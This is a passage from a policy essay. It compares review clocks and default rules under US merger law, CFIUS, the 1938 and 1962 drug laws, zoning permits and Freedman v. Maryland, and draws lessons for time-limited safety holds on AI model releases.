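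Simple deals move quickly under either system. A&O Shearman's *Fast or slow lane?* found that in 2025 the average unconditional first-phase clearance took 18 working days across the countries it surveyed, though complicated deals often faced long investigations and suspensions. The official count excludes the weeks or months that companies commonly spend discussing a draft filing with the Commission before submitting it.

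### What carries over to model releases

The two-stage structure would work well for AI releases. A short wait for everyone, followed by a longer one for the few releases that raise real concerns, would let most developers plan their launches with some confidence. The share of releases facing the longer wait would probably be higher than the 2.1% of mergers that draw a second request. Merger officials review about 2,000 deals a year, most of them routine, while an AI committee would review far fewer models, each covered by the rule because it might be dangerous. Deals over $10 billion, about a fifth of which drew a second request, may be a better comparison.

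An AI hold should also copy the rule that the second waiting period starts only once the developer has responded, but this rule is harder to apply to AI. A second request mainly covers documents and data that already exist, whereas an AI committee would often need an experiment that nobody has run, and the result might raise a new question. If the committee can keep adding tests before it accepts the response as complete, it can block the release indefinitely. The committee should have to list all its tests at the start of the hold, and an independent official should settle disputes over whether the developer has completed them.

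The role of the courts is more difficult because they have nothing comparable to merger law for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. In a merger case, a judge asks whether the deal may substantially lessen competition and can draw on decades of earlier decisions. In the dispute over Fable 5, even security experts had no agreed standard for what a jailbreak proved. A committee inside a company has a more basic problem, because a merger-style law would not let it seek an injunction against its own employer.

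The right to sue later is useful for a model that stays on the developer's servers. A court could order the developer to withdraw it, which is much easier than splitting up a merged company. Once a model's weights are published, a lawsuit could do almost nothing to undo the release.

The largest difference is that a merger closes once, on a known date, while a developer may change a model every few weeks after launch by retraining it, connecting it to new tools or loosening its safeguards. Starting a new 30-day wait for every change would delay security fixes by a month. But if changes never triggered a new wait, a developer could get a weak version cleared and then upgrade it into a model that the committee would have stopped.

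Merger law's rules for buying shares partly answer the question of when a model update should require a new filing. A buyer files to acquire shares up to a stated threshold. Once it has passed that threshold, it can keep buying for five years, but it must file and wait again before it reaches the next threshold. A similar rule for AI might let a developer update a model freely until the model reached a higher risk tier in cyber or biological tests, or until the developer decided to publish the weights.

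However, measuring what a model can do is much harder than counting shares, and the developer would normally be the first to know that an update had crossed the threshold. Merger law also relies on companies to report themselves. In fiscal 2025, the agencies received 31 "corrective" filings for purchases that had already closed.

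## The CFIUS clocks for foreign investment

The FDA can keep a trial on hold until it is satisfied, and US merger officials need a court to stop a deal. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can suspend a deal only while reviewing it, and only the President can prohibit one. This closely resembles a time-limited hold, in which a committee gives someone more senior time to decide.

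An executive order created CFIUS in 1975. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and White House offices are full members, including Defense, Commerce and the U.S. Trade Representative, according to its annual report for 2025. The committee considers only whether a foreign investment threatens national security.

CFIUS resembles an AI safety committee more than the other two older regimes do. Its members have to judge what a foreign owner might do years later, partly from intelligence that the companies never see, whereas FDA reviewers can study animal data and merger officials can read a company's sales records. CFIUS members also represent agencies with different priorities, so they may disagree even when they have read the same file. An AI committee that used classified cyber tests to predict how strangers might misuse a model would have much the same difficulties.

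CFIUS separates assessing a threat from deciding what to do about it. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the Director of National Intelligence must analyse the threat within 30 days of CFIUS accepting a filing and identify any known gaps in the intelligence. The director sits on the committee but has no vote and no say in policy. An AI rule could likewise give testers no say in whether to hold a release, so that they would be less tempted to skew results toward the decision they wanted.

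### From draft to decision

Most filings are voluntary. The main exceptions are certain investments in sensitive technology and some by buyers with foreign government backing. Companies still have good reason to file, because CFIUS's power to review a deal it has not already reviewed never expires (HSF Kramer, *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report*, 2026). A buyer that skips the review might have to sell the business years later.

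The table gives the legal limit for each stage and what happened to filings made in 2025.

| Stage | Limit | In 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on a draft notice | 10 business days | 5.35 on average |
| Acceptance of the formal notice | 10 business days | 3.44 on average |
| Review | 45 days | Median of 45 for cases that closed here |
| Investigation | 45 more days | Median of 91 in total for cases that closed here |
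| Extension | One, of 15 days | 8 notices |
| President's decision | 15 days | 2 decisions |
| Short-form declaration | 30 days | Median of 30 |

The 10-day limits apply only if the companies agree that CFIUS has jurisdiction. Under U.S. Treasury regulations, the 45-day review starts once staff have found the notice complete, sent it to every member and accepted it. A company therefore can't start the clock with an incomplete filing, and the weeks it spends on drafts don't count toward the 45 days.

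Congress lengthened the CFIUS review from 30 days to 45 in 2018, according to notes to the U.S. Code. Any voting member can then force an investigation by advising that the deal threatens national security and that the threat has not yet been mitigated. In an AI committee, a similar rule would let one member double the wait but not block the release.

The extension requires "extraordinary circumstances". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Completion or termination of investigation and report to the President* defines these as an event outside anyone's control or a need to protect national security. The second ground is broad enough to cover almost any difficult case. The procedure probably keeps extensions rare, because the head of the agency leading the case, or their deputy, has to sign a request explaining the circumstances, and CFIUS can extend an investigation only once.

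A case that uses every stage takes 120 days after acceptance. CFIUS cleared 67% of the deals it examined in 2025 within the first 30 or 45 days, but it seldom finished early. Cases that closed in review took 45.4 days on average, exceeding the 45-day limit only because deadlines that fall on a weekend or holiday move to the next business day. These figures support the worry that officials given a fixed period will use all of it.

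A company with a simple deal can file a declaration, normally of no more than five pages, instead of a full notice. CFIUS assessed 140 declarations in 2025 and cleared 92. In 36 cases it asked for a full notice, after those companies had already spent a month on the declaration. In another 11, CFIUS said it could not reach a conclusion from the declaration, which left the companies with neither a clearance nor an objection. They could file a full notice if they wanted certainty.

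The clocks also stop when Congress fails to fund the government. Three funding lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 stopped them for more than 120 days in total, which is as long as the whole statutory process. The longest lapse affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, but it stopped the clock for every case. CFIUS leaves these days out of its averages, and Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) warns clients that the published figures do not show how long a case actually takes.

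### Interim orders, agreements and safe harbour

Filing a voluntary notice does not automatically freeze a deal. If CFIUS sees a possible risk, it can suspend the deal for as long as the review or investigation lasts, or let it proceed under interim conditions. It imposed interim conditions on two of the notices filed in 2025.

CFIUS can also make a lasting agreement with the companies to reduce the risk. It cleared 15 of the 2025 notices this way. Such an agreement might keep certain data in the United States, limit who can enter a facility, or require a government-approved security officer. By law, CFIUS may accept only terms that resolve the concern, and it must consider whether they would work and whether officials could check compliance. A named list of customers with outside audits would meet these requirements much better than a promise to monitor a model's users "closely".

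These agreements create work long after the review ends. CFIUS was monitoring more than 200 of them when the Treasury revised its rules in the Federal Register (2024). An AI committee that often cleared models with conditions would need staff to check old releases as well as new ones.

Once CFIUS clears a deal, the companies have a "safe harbour". Neither CFIUS nor the President can normally reopen the case unless the companies gave false or incomplete information or seriously broke their agreement. AI developers would value this protection, so offering it might draw them into a voluntary scheme. But an AI safe harbour would need an exception for new evidence of danger, because people keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release. Under a CFIUS-style safe harbour for Fable 5, Amazon's jailbreak report alone would not have allowed officials to reopen the case, however serious the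 flaw.

### How 90 days become 180

Companies can ask to withdraw a notice at any time before CFIUS finishes, and CFIUS ordinarily agrees. If they refile, the regulations treat the filing as a new notice, with a new 45-day review and potentially another 45-day investigation. The CFIUS regulation on withdrawals doesn't limit how many times companies can do this, whereas a merger buyer can restart its first waiting period only once.

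Companies filed 207 notices in 2025, and CFIUS investigated 114. Companies withdrew 61, nearly all during the investigation, and refiled 51 of those. Clifford Chance puts the refiled share at 25% of notices, up from 20% in 2024 and 18% in 2023. CFIUS used its 15-day extension for only eight notices. Strict conditions on extensions achieve little if it is easier to restart the whole period by refiling.

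A company may have little choice about refiling. Suppose that on day 85 the buyer and CFIUS are still arguing over who may enter a data centre. CFIUS can't clear the deal until the security concern is resolved. If it recommends prohibition, or can't decide whether to, it must send the case to the President, who must announce a decision publicly. No court can review the President's findings, though the 2014 Ralls ruling lets companies challenge the fairness of the process. The companies would probably rather refile and negotiate for another 90 days. CFIUS reports that in most withdrawals it had already told the companies that their deal posed a risk, and they wanted more time to consider CFIUS's terms.

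Presidents rarely have to carry out the threat. In the ten years to 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices and presidents issued nine decisions. In 2025, companies gave up seven deals because CFIUS either found no terms that would remove the risk or proposed terms the companies would not accept.

Refiling also helps CFIUS, which can avoid sending the President a case it has not finished reviewing. While a notice is withdrawn, CFIUS can set a date for refiling and impose interim protections to keep the companies from completing a risky deal in the meantime. An AI rule that allowed refiling would need the same safeguards, or a developer could withdraw its filing and release the model while it was withdrawn.

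Some companies have the opposite incentive and respond slowly. The Treasury found that late replies to proposed terms had sometimes made it hard to finish an investigation in 45 days. In 2024 it proposed giving companies three business days to respond. Lawyers and companies objected that three days is too short for a business to work out how a security agreement would affect its operations, so it might accept terms it didn't understand. The final rule lets the committee's staff chair decide case by case whether to set a deadline, which must be at least three business days. If the companies miss it, CFIUS can reject their notice. The Treasury refused to set a deadline for CFIUS to propose terms, because nine agencies have to agree on them.

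The only limit Congress has set on refiling is that CFIUS may not ask a company to withdraw and refile a mandatory declaration, except to correct important errors. The statute sets no similar limit for full notices, which companies refile most often.

### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

In December 2023, Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy Pittsburgh-based U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. The deal soon became a political issue in Pennsylvania, Ohio and Michigan, swing states in the 2024 presidential election (Troutman, 2025). The companies filed with CFIUS in March 2024 and refiled in June, according to *US decision on Nippon's bid for US Steel pushed back*. Many of the later dates come from the companies' *Petition for Review* (2025), the lawsuit challenging the prohibition.

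| Date | Event | State of the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2024 | President Biden says U.S. Steel should stay American-owned | Not yet running |
| Late March | The companies file | First 90 days begin |
| June | They withdraw and refile | Second 90 days begin |
| 31 August | CFIUS sends a letter listing security risks | 23 days left |
| 17 September | CFIUS lets them refile again | Third 90 days follow |
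| 5 November | Presidential election | 48 days left |
| 23 December | CFIUS refers the deal to Biden without a consensus | President's 15 days begin |
| 3 January 2025 | Biden prohibits the deal | 4 days left |
| April | President Trump orders a new review | New review begins |
| June | Trump approves the deal with conditions | Case ends |

CFIUS never exceeded a statutory limit in 2024, yet its work took about nine months. The companies got their approval about 15 months after they first filed.

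The September refiling did the most to tie the review to the election, because it pushed the decision past the vote. Chou and Sracic of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, write that CFIUS had seemed ready to block the deal early that month but let the companies refile after protests from U.S. Steel's management and some steelworkers. Without the refiling, the investigation would have ended on 23 September, and Biden might have had to announce a decision by 8 October, four weeks before the vote. VOA's *US decision on Nippon bid for US Steel pushed to after election* described the delay as a "ray of hope" for the companies.

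The official reason, according to a person familiar with the case who spoke to Mason, a Reuters reporter, was that CFIUS needed more time to understand the effect on national security and talk to the companies. This may well be true, and it doesn't rule out a political motive. Biden, Kamala Harris and Donald Trump had all said they wanted U.S. Steel to stay American-owned, so none of them had much to gain from a public argument over the evidence in October.

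The companies argued that the review was a sham because Biden had made up his mind before it began. They pointed to his statement of 14 March and the steelworkers' union's endorsement of him six days later. They also said CFIUS gave them one business day to answer its August letter, and that its staff later admitted having no authority to negotiate a proposed security agreement. The chief executive of Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival bidder for U.S. Steel, had told investors in March that CFIUS was "just cover for a President to kill a deal".

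These are one side's allegations, and the Cleveland-Cliffs chief executive dismissed the companies' lawsuits as an attempt to blame others for their own failure. But Biden publicly committed himself on the outcome before the review began, when no agency could yet advise him on the security risk, and the fixed periods could not prevent that.

Biden prohibited the deal in January, 17 days before he left office. If CFIUS had let the companies refile once more in December, a new 90-day period would have run into late March and left the decision to Trump.

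Trump reopened the case anyway. CFIUS's annual report mentions a deal that companies filed in 2024 and a President prohibited in 2025, and says a fresh review led to a security agreement. The report names no company, but the description fits Nippon Steel. The companies had already offered an agreement in September 2024, with a majority of U.S. citizens on U.S. Steel's board and monitors approved by CFIUS. The later agreement may have given the government more, so the reversal doesn't prove that Biden's reasons were purely political. The case shows that a prohibition can be less final than a clearance under CFIUS's rules. An AI developer with a blocked model might wait for a new administration instead of fixing the problem.

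Outsiders could follow this case only because the companies and politicians discussed it publicly. CFIUS normally has to keep even the existence of a filing secret, so the public can't tell whether refiling those 51 notices from 2025 gave officials time to study a risk or delayed a decision past an awkward date. An AI committee could publish the date of each restart and a one-line reason for it without revealing anything about the model.

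The case also shows the danger of letting someone who has already taken a side break a deadlock. The companies believed that Defense, State and the Treasury thought the proposed agreement would deal with any risk, while the U.S. Trade Representative led the opposition. Whatever the real split, the law left the decision to Biden, who had announced his view nine months earlier. The equivalent in an AI company would be a divided safety committee referring a model to a chief executive who has already announced its launch date.

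## What happens when the period expires

CFIUS could not agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, so the decision went to the President. An AI safety committee might also reach its deadline without agreeing or without finishing its review. Whoever writes the hold rule has to decide in advance what happens in that case, and lawmakers in other fields have used four main approaches.

| If the reviewer stays silent | Who has to act | Who gains from delay | Likelier mistake | Examples |
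|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filer may proceed, with protection from later action | The reviewer, before the deadline | The filer | A harmful project goes ahead and is hard to stop | EU merger review |
| The filer may proceed at its own risk | The reviewer, before or after the deadline | The filer, but less securely | A harmful project starts and officials stop it late | New drug trials; US merger waits |
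| The request counts as refused, or the hold continues | The filer | Cautious reviewers and the filer's rivals | A harmless project waits | Clinical holds; drug sales since 1962 |
| The case passes to a higher authority or court | The higher authority | Whoever that authority's own silence would favour | A hurried or political decision | CFIUS deadlocks; film censorship after 1965 |

The FRONTIER Act falls between the first two rows. When an order lapses, the model isn't thereby approved, but the Secretary of Commerce can't issue the order again on the same facts.

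Suppose a committee runs out of time on ten releases, nine harmless and one dangerous. If the default is permission, all ten go ahead. If the default is refusal, the dangerous model is held back, but so are the nine harmless ones. If each of those nine delays costs $20 million, the total is $180 million. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion in damage, so refusal would cost less than the expected damage if the dangerous model had more than an 18% chance of doing that much harm.

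Reviewers are most likely to run out of time on difficult cases, so the releases still pending on the last day will probably be riskier than average, though nobody knows by how much.

Treating silence as refusal can help the filer by giving it a decision to appeal. In England, someone who applies for planning permission and hears nothing within the time limit, usually eight weeks for a small project, can appeal to the national government as though the council had refused. But if a clinical hold continues because the FDA is late with its reply, the drug company still can't start its trial and has no refusal to appeal.

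Referring a case to a higher body works only if the rule also says what happens when that body doesn't decide. Otherwise a committee could refer a model to the board on day 29, the board could fail to meet, and the model's release would still be unresolved.

### Automatic approval of drugs, 1938 to 1962

The United States tried automatic approval for new medicines for 24 years. In 1937, a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison similar to antifreeze. The product killed 107 people, many of them children, according to Bren (2001) in the FDA's magazine. The law didn't require companies to show that a drug was safe, so officials could only fine the company $26,100 for labeling the product an elixir, which by definition contains alcohol, when it contained none.

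In June 1938, the U.S. Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to file safety studies before selling a new drug. A company's application took effect on the 60th day after filing unless the government postponed that date in writing, to day 180 at the latest. To refuse an application, officials had to notify the company, offer it a hearing and issue an order before the application took effect.

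The deadline also changed what officials had to prove. Before day 60, they could refuse a drug because the company's tests were inadequate or because they had "insufficient information" to judge its safety. After that, gaps in the evidence were no longer enough. Officials could suspend sales only if new experience or new kinds of tests showed that the drug was unsafe, or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact, and they had to offer another hearing first.

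In an oral history published by the FDA, Frances Kelsey, who joined the agency as a medical reviewer in 1960, described a reminder that went round on the 59th day of every application. People feared that somebody would be "asleep at the switch", and she understood that this had happened once.

#### Thalidomide

According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the William S. Merrell Company applied on 12 September 1960 to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale abroad. Kelsey had been at the agency for six weeks. Her supervisors gave her the application because they thought a sleeping pill would be easy to review.

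Kelsey and two colleagues, a chemist and a pharmacologist, found problems. The long-term toxicity studies were too short, and nobody had shown how well the body absorbed the drug. The chemist, who had trained in Germany, found mistakes in the company's translations of German documents. Kelsey thought most of the doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than scientific studies.

Contrary to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, Kelsey did not have to prove the drug unsafe to reject it, because the 1938 Act also allowed refusal for insufficient information. But a formal refusal required notice and a chance for a hearing before the application took effect, which was a lot to fit into 60 days.

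Kelsey instead told Merrell that its application was incomplete. Under the practice Bren describes, the application then counted as withdrawn, and a new 60-day period began each time the company resubmitted it with more data. Reviewers had to be specific about what was missing, and Kelsey recalled that it wasn't "sporting" to set an application aside and then slip in an objection as time ran out. But no rule limited how many times reviewers could find an application incomplete.

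| Date | Days after first filing | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 1960 | 0 | Merrell files |
| 11 November 1960 | 60 | Without a reply, the application would have taken effect |
| Late January or early February 1961 | About 140 | Kelsey reads a doctor's letter reporting nerve damage in patients |
| 11 March 1961 | 180 | Latest date to which officials could have postponed the first application |
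| 30 November 1961 | 444 | Merrell tells the FDA that the German maker is withdrawing the drug |
| 8 March 1962 | 542 | Merrell withdraws its application |

The letter, in the *British Medical Journal*, described painful tingling in patients' arms and feet after long use. It led Kelsey to ask what the drug might do to a fetus exposed for months. Merrell had no good answer but offered to put a warning on the label. By November 1961 doctors in Europe had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. More than 10,000 children in 46 countries are thought to have been born with them.

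Kelsey said that her objections were largely theoretical and that the news about birth defects surprised her. She had refused to treat missing evidence as evidence of safety, and she could keep refusing because she could restart the review period. If officials had been able to postpone the application only once, to day 180, Merrell could have been selling thalidomide for more than eight months before the news arrived.

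One famous success doesn't show that every reviewer should have unlimited power to restart the clock. Merrell wanted thalidomide on sale for Christmas, and its representative complained to Kelsey's superiors that she was unreasonable. If the drug had been harmless, her repeated letters would have looked like obstruction. The same power could have kept a useful medicine from patients for years, and that mistake would probably have attracted much less attention.

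Kelsey also said it was best to settle every problem before the deadline, because withdrawing an application after it had taken effect was "quite a tedious procedure". Strong protection after expiry therefore has a drawback for applicants too, because a reviewer who can't easily correct a mistake later has more reason to object now.

Merrell handed out more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for research, and the doctors gave them to nearly 20,000 patients. The FDA didn't learn how widely Merrell had distributed the tablets until after the company withdrew its application. The agency identified 17 affected children in the United States, though some of their mothers had obtained the drug abroad. An AI developer could similarly use an "extended test" to distribute a model widely during a hold.

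#### What Congress changed in 1962

The near miss revived a drug bill that had stalled in Congress. The *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which became law on 10 October, ended automatic approval, so a company could no longer sell a new drug unless the government had explicitly approved it.

Congress kept a deadline for the government, which had 180 days from filing, or longer if the company agreed, to approve the drug or offer the company a hearing on whether it could be approved. The company had 30 days to accept. The hearing normally had to begin within the next 90 days, and the final order was due within 90 days of the date set for final briefs. But if officials missed any of these dates, the drug stayed off the market.

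Congress also made approvals easier to undo. The government could now withdraw approval if new evidence meant that a drug was "not shown to be safe", and no longer had to prove that it was dangerous. In an emergency, the cabinet secretary for health could suspend an approval at once and offer a quick hearing afterwards. The secretary had to make that decision personally rather than delegate it to FDA staff, which was a sensible check on such a drastic power.

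Thousands of older drugs were already on the market under the previous rules. The 1962 law reclassified every application then in effect as "approved", including any that had taken effect because the FDA did not act in time. The law also required proof that a drug worked, but it gave the older drugs two years before the government could withdraw them for lacking that proof for their existing uses.

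The FDA then hired the National Academy of Sciences to check whether the older drugs worked. The academy's panels covered about 3,400 formulations between 1966 and 1969, and the FDA spent much of the next 15 years acting on the results, often in court. By 1984 it had found about a third of the drugs ineffective. In 1973, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a company that sold drugs made from citrus compounds. The company had given the FDA no adequate controlled studies of the drugs, and argued that a clause protecting certain older products exempted them from the new standard.

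These figures are weak evidence against automatic approval because before 1962 the FDA generally reviewed drugs for safety, not effectiveness. Even a careful reviewer would have let many ineffective drugs through. The figures do show how long it can take to revisit permissions once companies and customers rely on them.

For two decades, critics argued that the new system gave Americans slower access to medicines than people in other countries had. Delay is the expected error when the regulator's silence keeps a product off the market, and its harm is harder to see than a child's birth defect.

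### Building permits and wireless antennas

Deemed approval has survived in areas where mistakes do less harm. Minnesota gives cities 60 days to decide most zoning requests, and a request they haven't denied by then is approved. A city can take up to 60 more days if it gives written reasons before the first period ends.

Minnesota law also covers deadlock by treating a failed motion to approve a request as a denial, provided that the members who voted against it state their reasons on the record. An AI committee with an even number of members would need a similar rule, or a tied vote could lead to the release of a model that half the members thought dangerous.

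Under federal rules for wireless antennas, the effect of a missed deadline depends on the type of request. If a company wants to change equipment on an existing tower without making the tower substantially larger, the local authority has 60 days to decide. If it misses that deadline, the request is granted once the company notifies it in writing. Under rules from 2018, a city normally has 60 days to decide on a small antenna on an existing structure and 90 days for one that needs a new structure. If the city misses these deadlines, the permit isn't granted automatically, but the company can go to court, where there is a presumption against the city.

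For AI, a committee's silence might be enough to allow a minor update to a model it has already reviewed, while a model with new abilities would need an explicit decision.

Planning officials who run out of time can avoid a default approval by refusing the application. The applicant then gets a denial that may have little to do with the project and has to appeal or start again. Such refusals are hard to count because officials usually cite some other reason. The FDA's "incomplete" letters are better documented. Kelsey's letters were based on real faults, but the 59th-day reminder existed to make sure a letter went out in time if anyone was worried.

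Requiring written reasons should discourage empty refusals, but only if a committee faces consequences for omitting them. In *Hans Hagen Homes v. City of Minnetrista* (2007), the Minnesota Supreme Court declined to treat a request as approved when the city had voted against it in time but had not sent the applicant its written reasons by the deadline. If a committee refused an AI release without giving reasons, a court or a higher official could order it to provide them within a few days. That would be more proportionate than releasing the model because of a clerical failure.

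### Why the Constitution may require a short limit

In the United States, a government-imposed hold may also have to satisfy the First Amendment's protections for speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which officials stop people from publishing something before any court has found it unlawful.

The leading case on time limits is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland had convicted a Baltimore film exhibitor for showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to the state's censors, even though the state admitted that the film was harmless and would have received a licence. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the censorship system as a whole gave exhibitors too little protection.

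Maryland's censors had no deadline. If they rejected a film, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade a judge before showing it. In the one reported case that gave a figure, the first court decision took four months and the final win took six. Maryland's highest court had overturned the censors in every reported case, so the exhibitors were usually right, but they won too late to matter much.

Under *Freedman*, a state could require exhibitors to submit films in advance, but the censor had to prove that a film lacked constitutional protection. The censor had a "specified brief period" to license the film or go to court to stop it. Any restraint before a final court ruling could last only for the shortest fixed period a judge needed to decide properly, and the ruling had to come promptly. Two justices would have banned film censorship no matter how quick the process was.

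The Court didn't set a number of days. It pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books, which required a hearing one day after the dispute was ready to be heard and a decision within two days of the hearing. Films could follow a different timetable because distributors plan openings well in advance. An exhibitor might submit a film early enough to get a final ruling before the opening and safely advertise the date. Otherwise, the Court warned, an exhibitor might win the case after the best time to show the film had passed.

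Three years after *Freedman*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a Chicago film ordinance that gave officials 50 to 57 days before they had to go to court. *Freedman* had already led most censors to stop. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, every remaining censoring state stopped within two years except Maryland, which rewrote its law. Strict procedural requirements can therefore end a system of review even when the courts allow the review itself, and the same safeguards could have that effect on AI release holds.

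#### Is releasing a model speech?

*Freedman* would bind an AI committee only if releasing a model counts as protected speech, which is disputed. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer that publishes a model's weights could make a similar argument. Developers can also point out, as the Cato Institute does, that people use AI to produce speech.

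The government would reply that people can read source code but not the billions of numbers that make up a model, and that breaking into a power grid is conduct, even if the program that does it also expresses something. It could also argue that the hold doesn't depend on the ideas a model expresses. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a permit system for events in a public park didn't need *Freedman*'s procedures, because it didn't depend on what anyone planned to say. A hold based on a model's skill at cyberattacks looks more like that permit system than a hold based on the political views in its output would. But a hold on a model because it explains how to make a pathogen is harder to classify, since the danger comes from the information itself.

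If *Freedman* did apply, the FRONTIER Act would be vulnerable. Its provisional orders can last 45 days, close to the range the Court rejected in Chicago, and developers can generally challenge only a final order. A committee would also bear the burden of proof, so it would struggle to justify a lasting hold only because the developer's tests were incomplete. Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to *Freedman* by requiring the government to go to court, though it omits the brief restraint the Court allowed while a judge decided.

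### Notice and a chance to reply

Even if releasing a model isn't speech, the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law. The best guide is a dispute involving Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners. Ralls bought four small companies that were developing wind farms near a Navy installation in Oregon. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop construction and restricted its access to the sites. In September 2012, President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the companies.

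In *Ralls v CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the government had denied Ralls a fair process. The company knew about the review and could present its case, but it never saw the evidence against it. The court held that such a company must receive notice of the official action, the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to rebut that evidence. The government could keep classified material secret, and the President didn't have to reveal his thinking on sensitive security questions. If CFIUS gave the company a fair process, the President didn't need to repeat it.

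Under *Ralls*, if an AI hold were based partly on classified tests, the committee could withhold the details of a secret cyber benchmark but would have to disclose an unclassified report of a jailbreak. Anthropic received only oral evidence on the evening that Commerce restricted Fable 5, and it would have had a decent argument for seeing any unclassified report. In an emergency, though, courts sometimes let the government act first and hear the other side soon afterwards.

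*Ralls* also shows that a court may review a hold after it expires. Courts normally refuse to rule on a dispute that is over, and CFIUS's order had lasted only 57 days before the President's order replaced it. The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear this part of the case because 57 days was too short to take a challenge through the Supreme Court. A developer might therefore be able to contest a 30-day hold after it ends, and get a ruling that could help with later launches, if it can show that the committee is reasonably likely to impose a similar hold on it again.

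The right to reply may not change the result. After the ruling, a lower court ordered CFIUS to give Ralls its unclassified material, accept a written rebuttal and send the President an updated recommendation, according to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* reported that the litigation had not changed the decision that Ralls must sell. The case still gives officials a reason to record evidence that can withstand a rebuttal, and in a dispute as technical as the one over Fable 5, a rebuttal could easily expose a mistake.

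#### If the committee is private

These limits apply to the government. A committee inside OpenAI can hold back the company's model for as long as the company's rules allow, because the Constitution doesn't protect a company from its own decision not to publish. The committee's powers come from OpenAI's governing documents and its agreements with state officials.

The position changes if the government is really making the decision. If a law requires a committee to block certain models, or officials tell its members how to vote, a developer could argue that the committee is acting for the government. A law that gave an industry committee power over competing companies would raise another objection, because courts have been wary of letting private bodies regulate their rivals without government supervision.

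A private committee has a different weakness at expiry, because a board that can require a model to stay back until the committee decides can usually change that rule the night before a launch. An agreement with an outside party helps because the company then can't change the rule alone. Private committees would also do well to follow *Ralls* voluntarily by showing the engineers the evidence and giving them two days to answer. This takes little time and can reveal that a worrying score came from a broken test.

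### Should expiry protect the developer from later action?

Developers have a good argument for some protection after the period expires. A hospital that builds its records system around a model needs to know that officials won't withdraw the model six months later over a report they already had during the review. Protection also gives reviewers a reason to raise objections on time. Without it, a committee could let every deadline pass and still threaten to act against each release.

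A missed deadline should not give a developer the same lasting protection as a written clearance, because a committee that examines a model and clears it in writing has made a judgement that others can check. The 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treated the two alike. Once an application had taken effect, officials had to prove the drug unsafe, even if nobody had read the file. Full protection after a missed deadline would also reward developers for submitting a confusing mass of results and hoping that time ran out.

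It would make more sense for expiry to protect the developer from punishment for launching, but not from an order to stop. A developer that waited the full period and told the truth should not be fined for releasing the model. The committee should still be able to act on new evidence, as the FDA can during a drug trial, and on old evidence if it explains in writing why it didn't act earlier. A written clearance could carry stronger protection, so the committee would normally need new evidence to reopen the case. Developers would then have a reason to help the committee finish its review rather than hope the period expires first.

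A right to act later is no use once weights are published, so for open-weight releases the committee's silence should not count as permission. The developer should withhold the model until the committee or a higher authority approves it, and should be able to go to court if neither answers.

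## How deadlines and launch dates change safety decisions

Reviewers know when a deadline is coming, so it can affect their decision long before it expires. Researchers have studied this most closely in drug approval, where every decision has a date and a drug that turns out to be dangerous may later get a warning label or leave the market. They broadly agree that approvals cluster near deadlines, but they have argued since 2008 about whether the drugs approved then are less safe.

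### The FDA's user-fee deadlines

The deadlines in these studies apply when a company asks to sell a drug, usually years after the 30-day review of its first trial. In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing drugs and spend the money on staff. In exchange, the FDA was to decide within six months on "priority" drugs, which promise a real improvement over existing treatments, and within 12 months on standard ones. After 1997, the standard deadline fell to ten months. If the FDA finished fewer than nine in ten reviews on time, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its reviewers.

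In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and found more safety problems among the deadline approvals. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues used a longer run of data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), and examined the timing of approvals separately from what happened to the drugs afterwards.

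Their timing analysis covers 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the hazard of approval, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug that month if it hasn't already. If 50 drugs are waiting at the start of month six and the FDA approves ten of them that month, the hazard is 20%. A hazard ratio is one hazard divided by another, so if the hazard in month six used to be 2%, the ratio is 10.

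For priority drugs, the ratio was 2.1 in month four and 17.5 in month six, when the deadline fell. These ratios evidently compare the same month of review under the two systems, since the figures for the years before the deadlines are their exact reciprocals. A priority drug still waiting in month six was therefore about 17 times as likely to win approval that month as it would have been before the deadlines, after adjusting for staff numbers, the year and the company. The bunching extended past the deadline, with ratios of 11.1 in month seven, 1.5 in month eight and 9.7 in month nine.

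The results for standard drugs are more persuasive, because the deadline moved and the approvals moved with it. The table gives the hazard ratios.

| Month of review | 12-month deadline (drugs submitted 1993–1997) | 10-month deadline (after 1997) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 11 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 | 11.7 | 3.8 |
| 13 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| 14 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

Approvals were unlikely in month ten until it became the deadline. The drop after month ten is less clear, since the ratios for months 11 and 12 are not statistically different from the ratio for month ten. But the peak's move from month 12 to month ten is hard to explain without the deadline.

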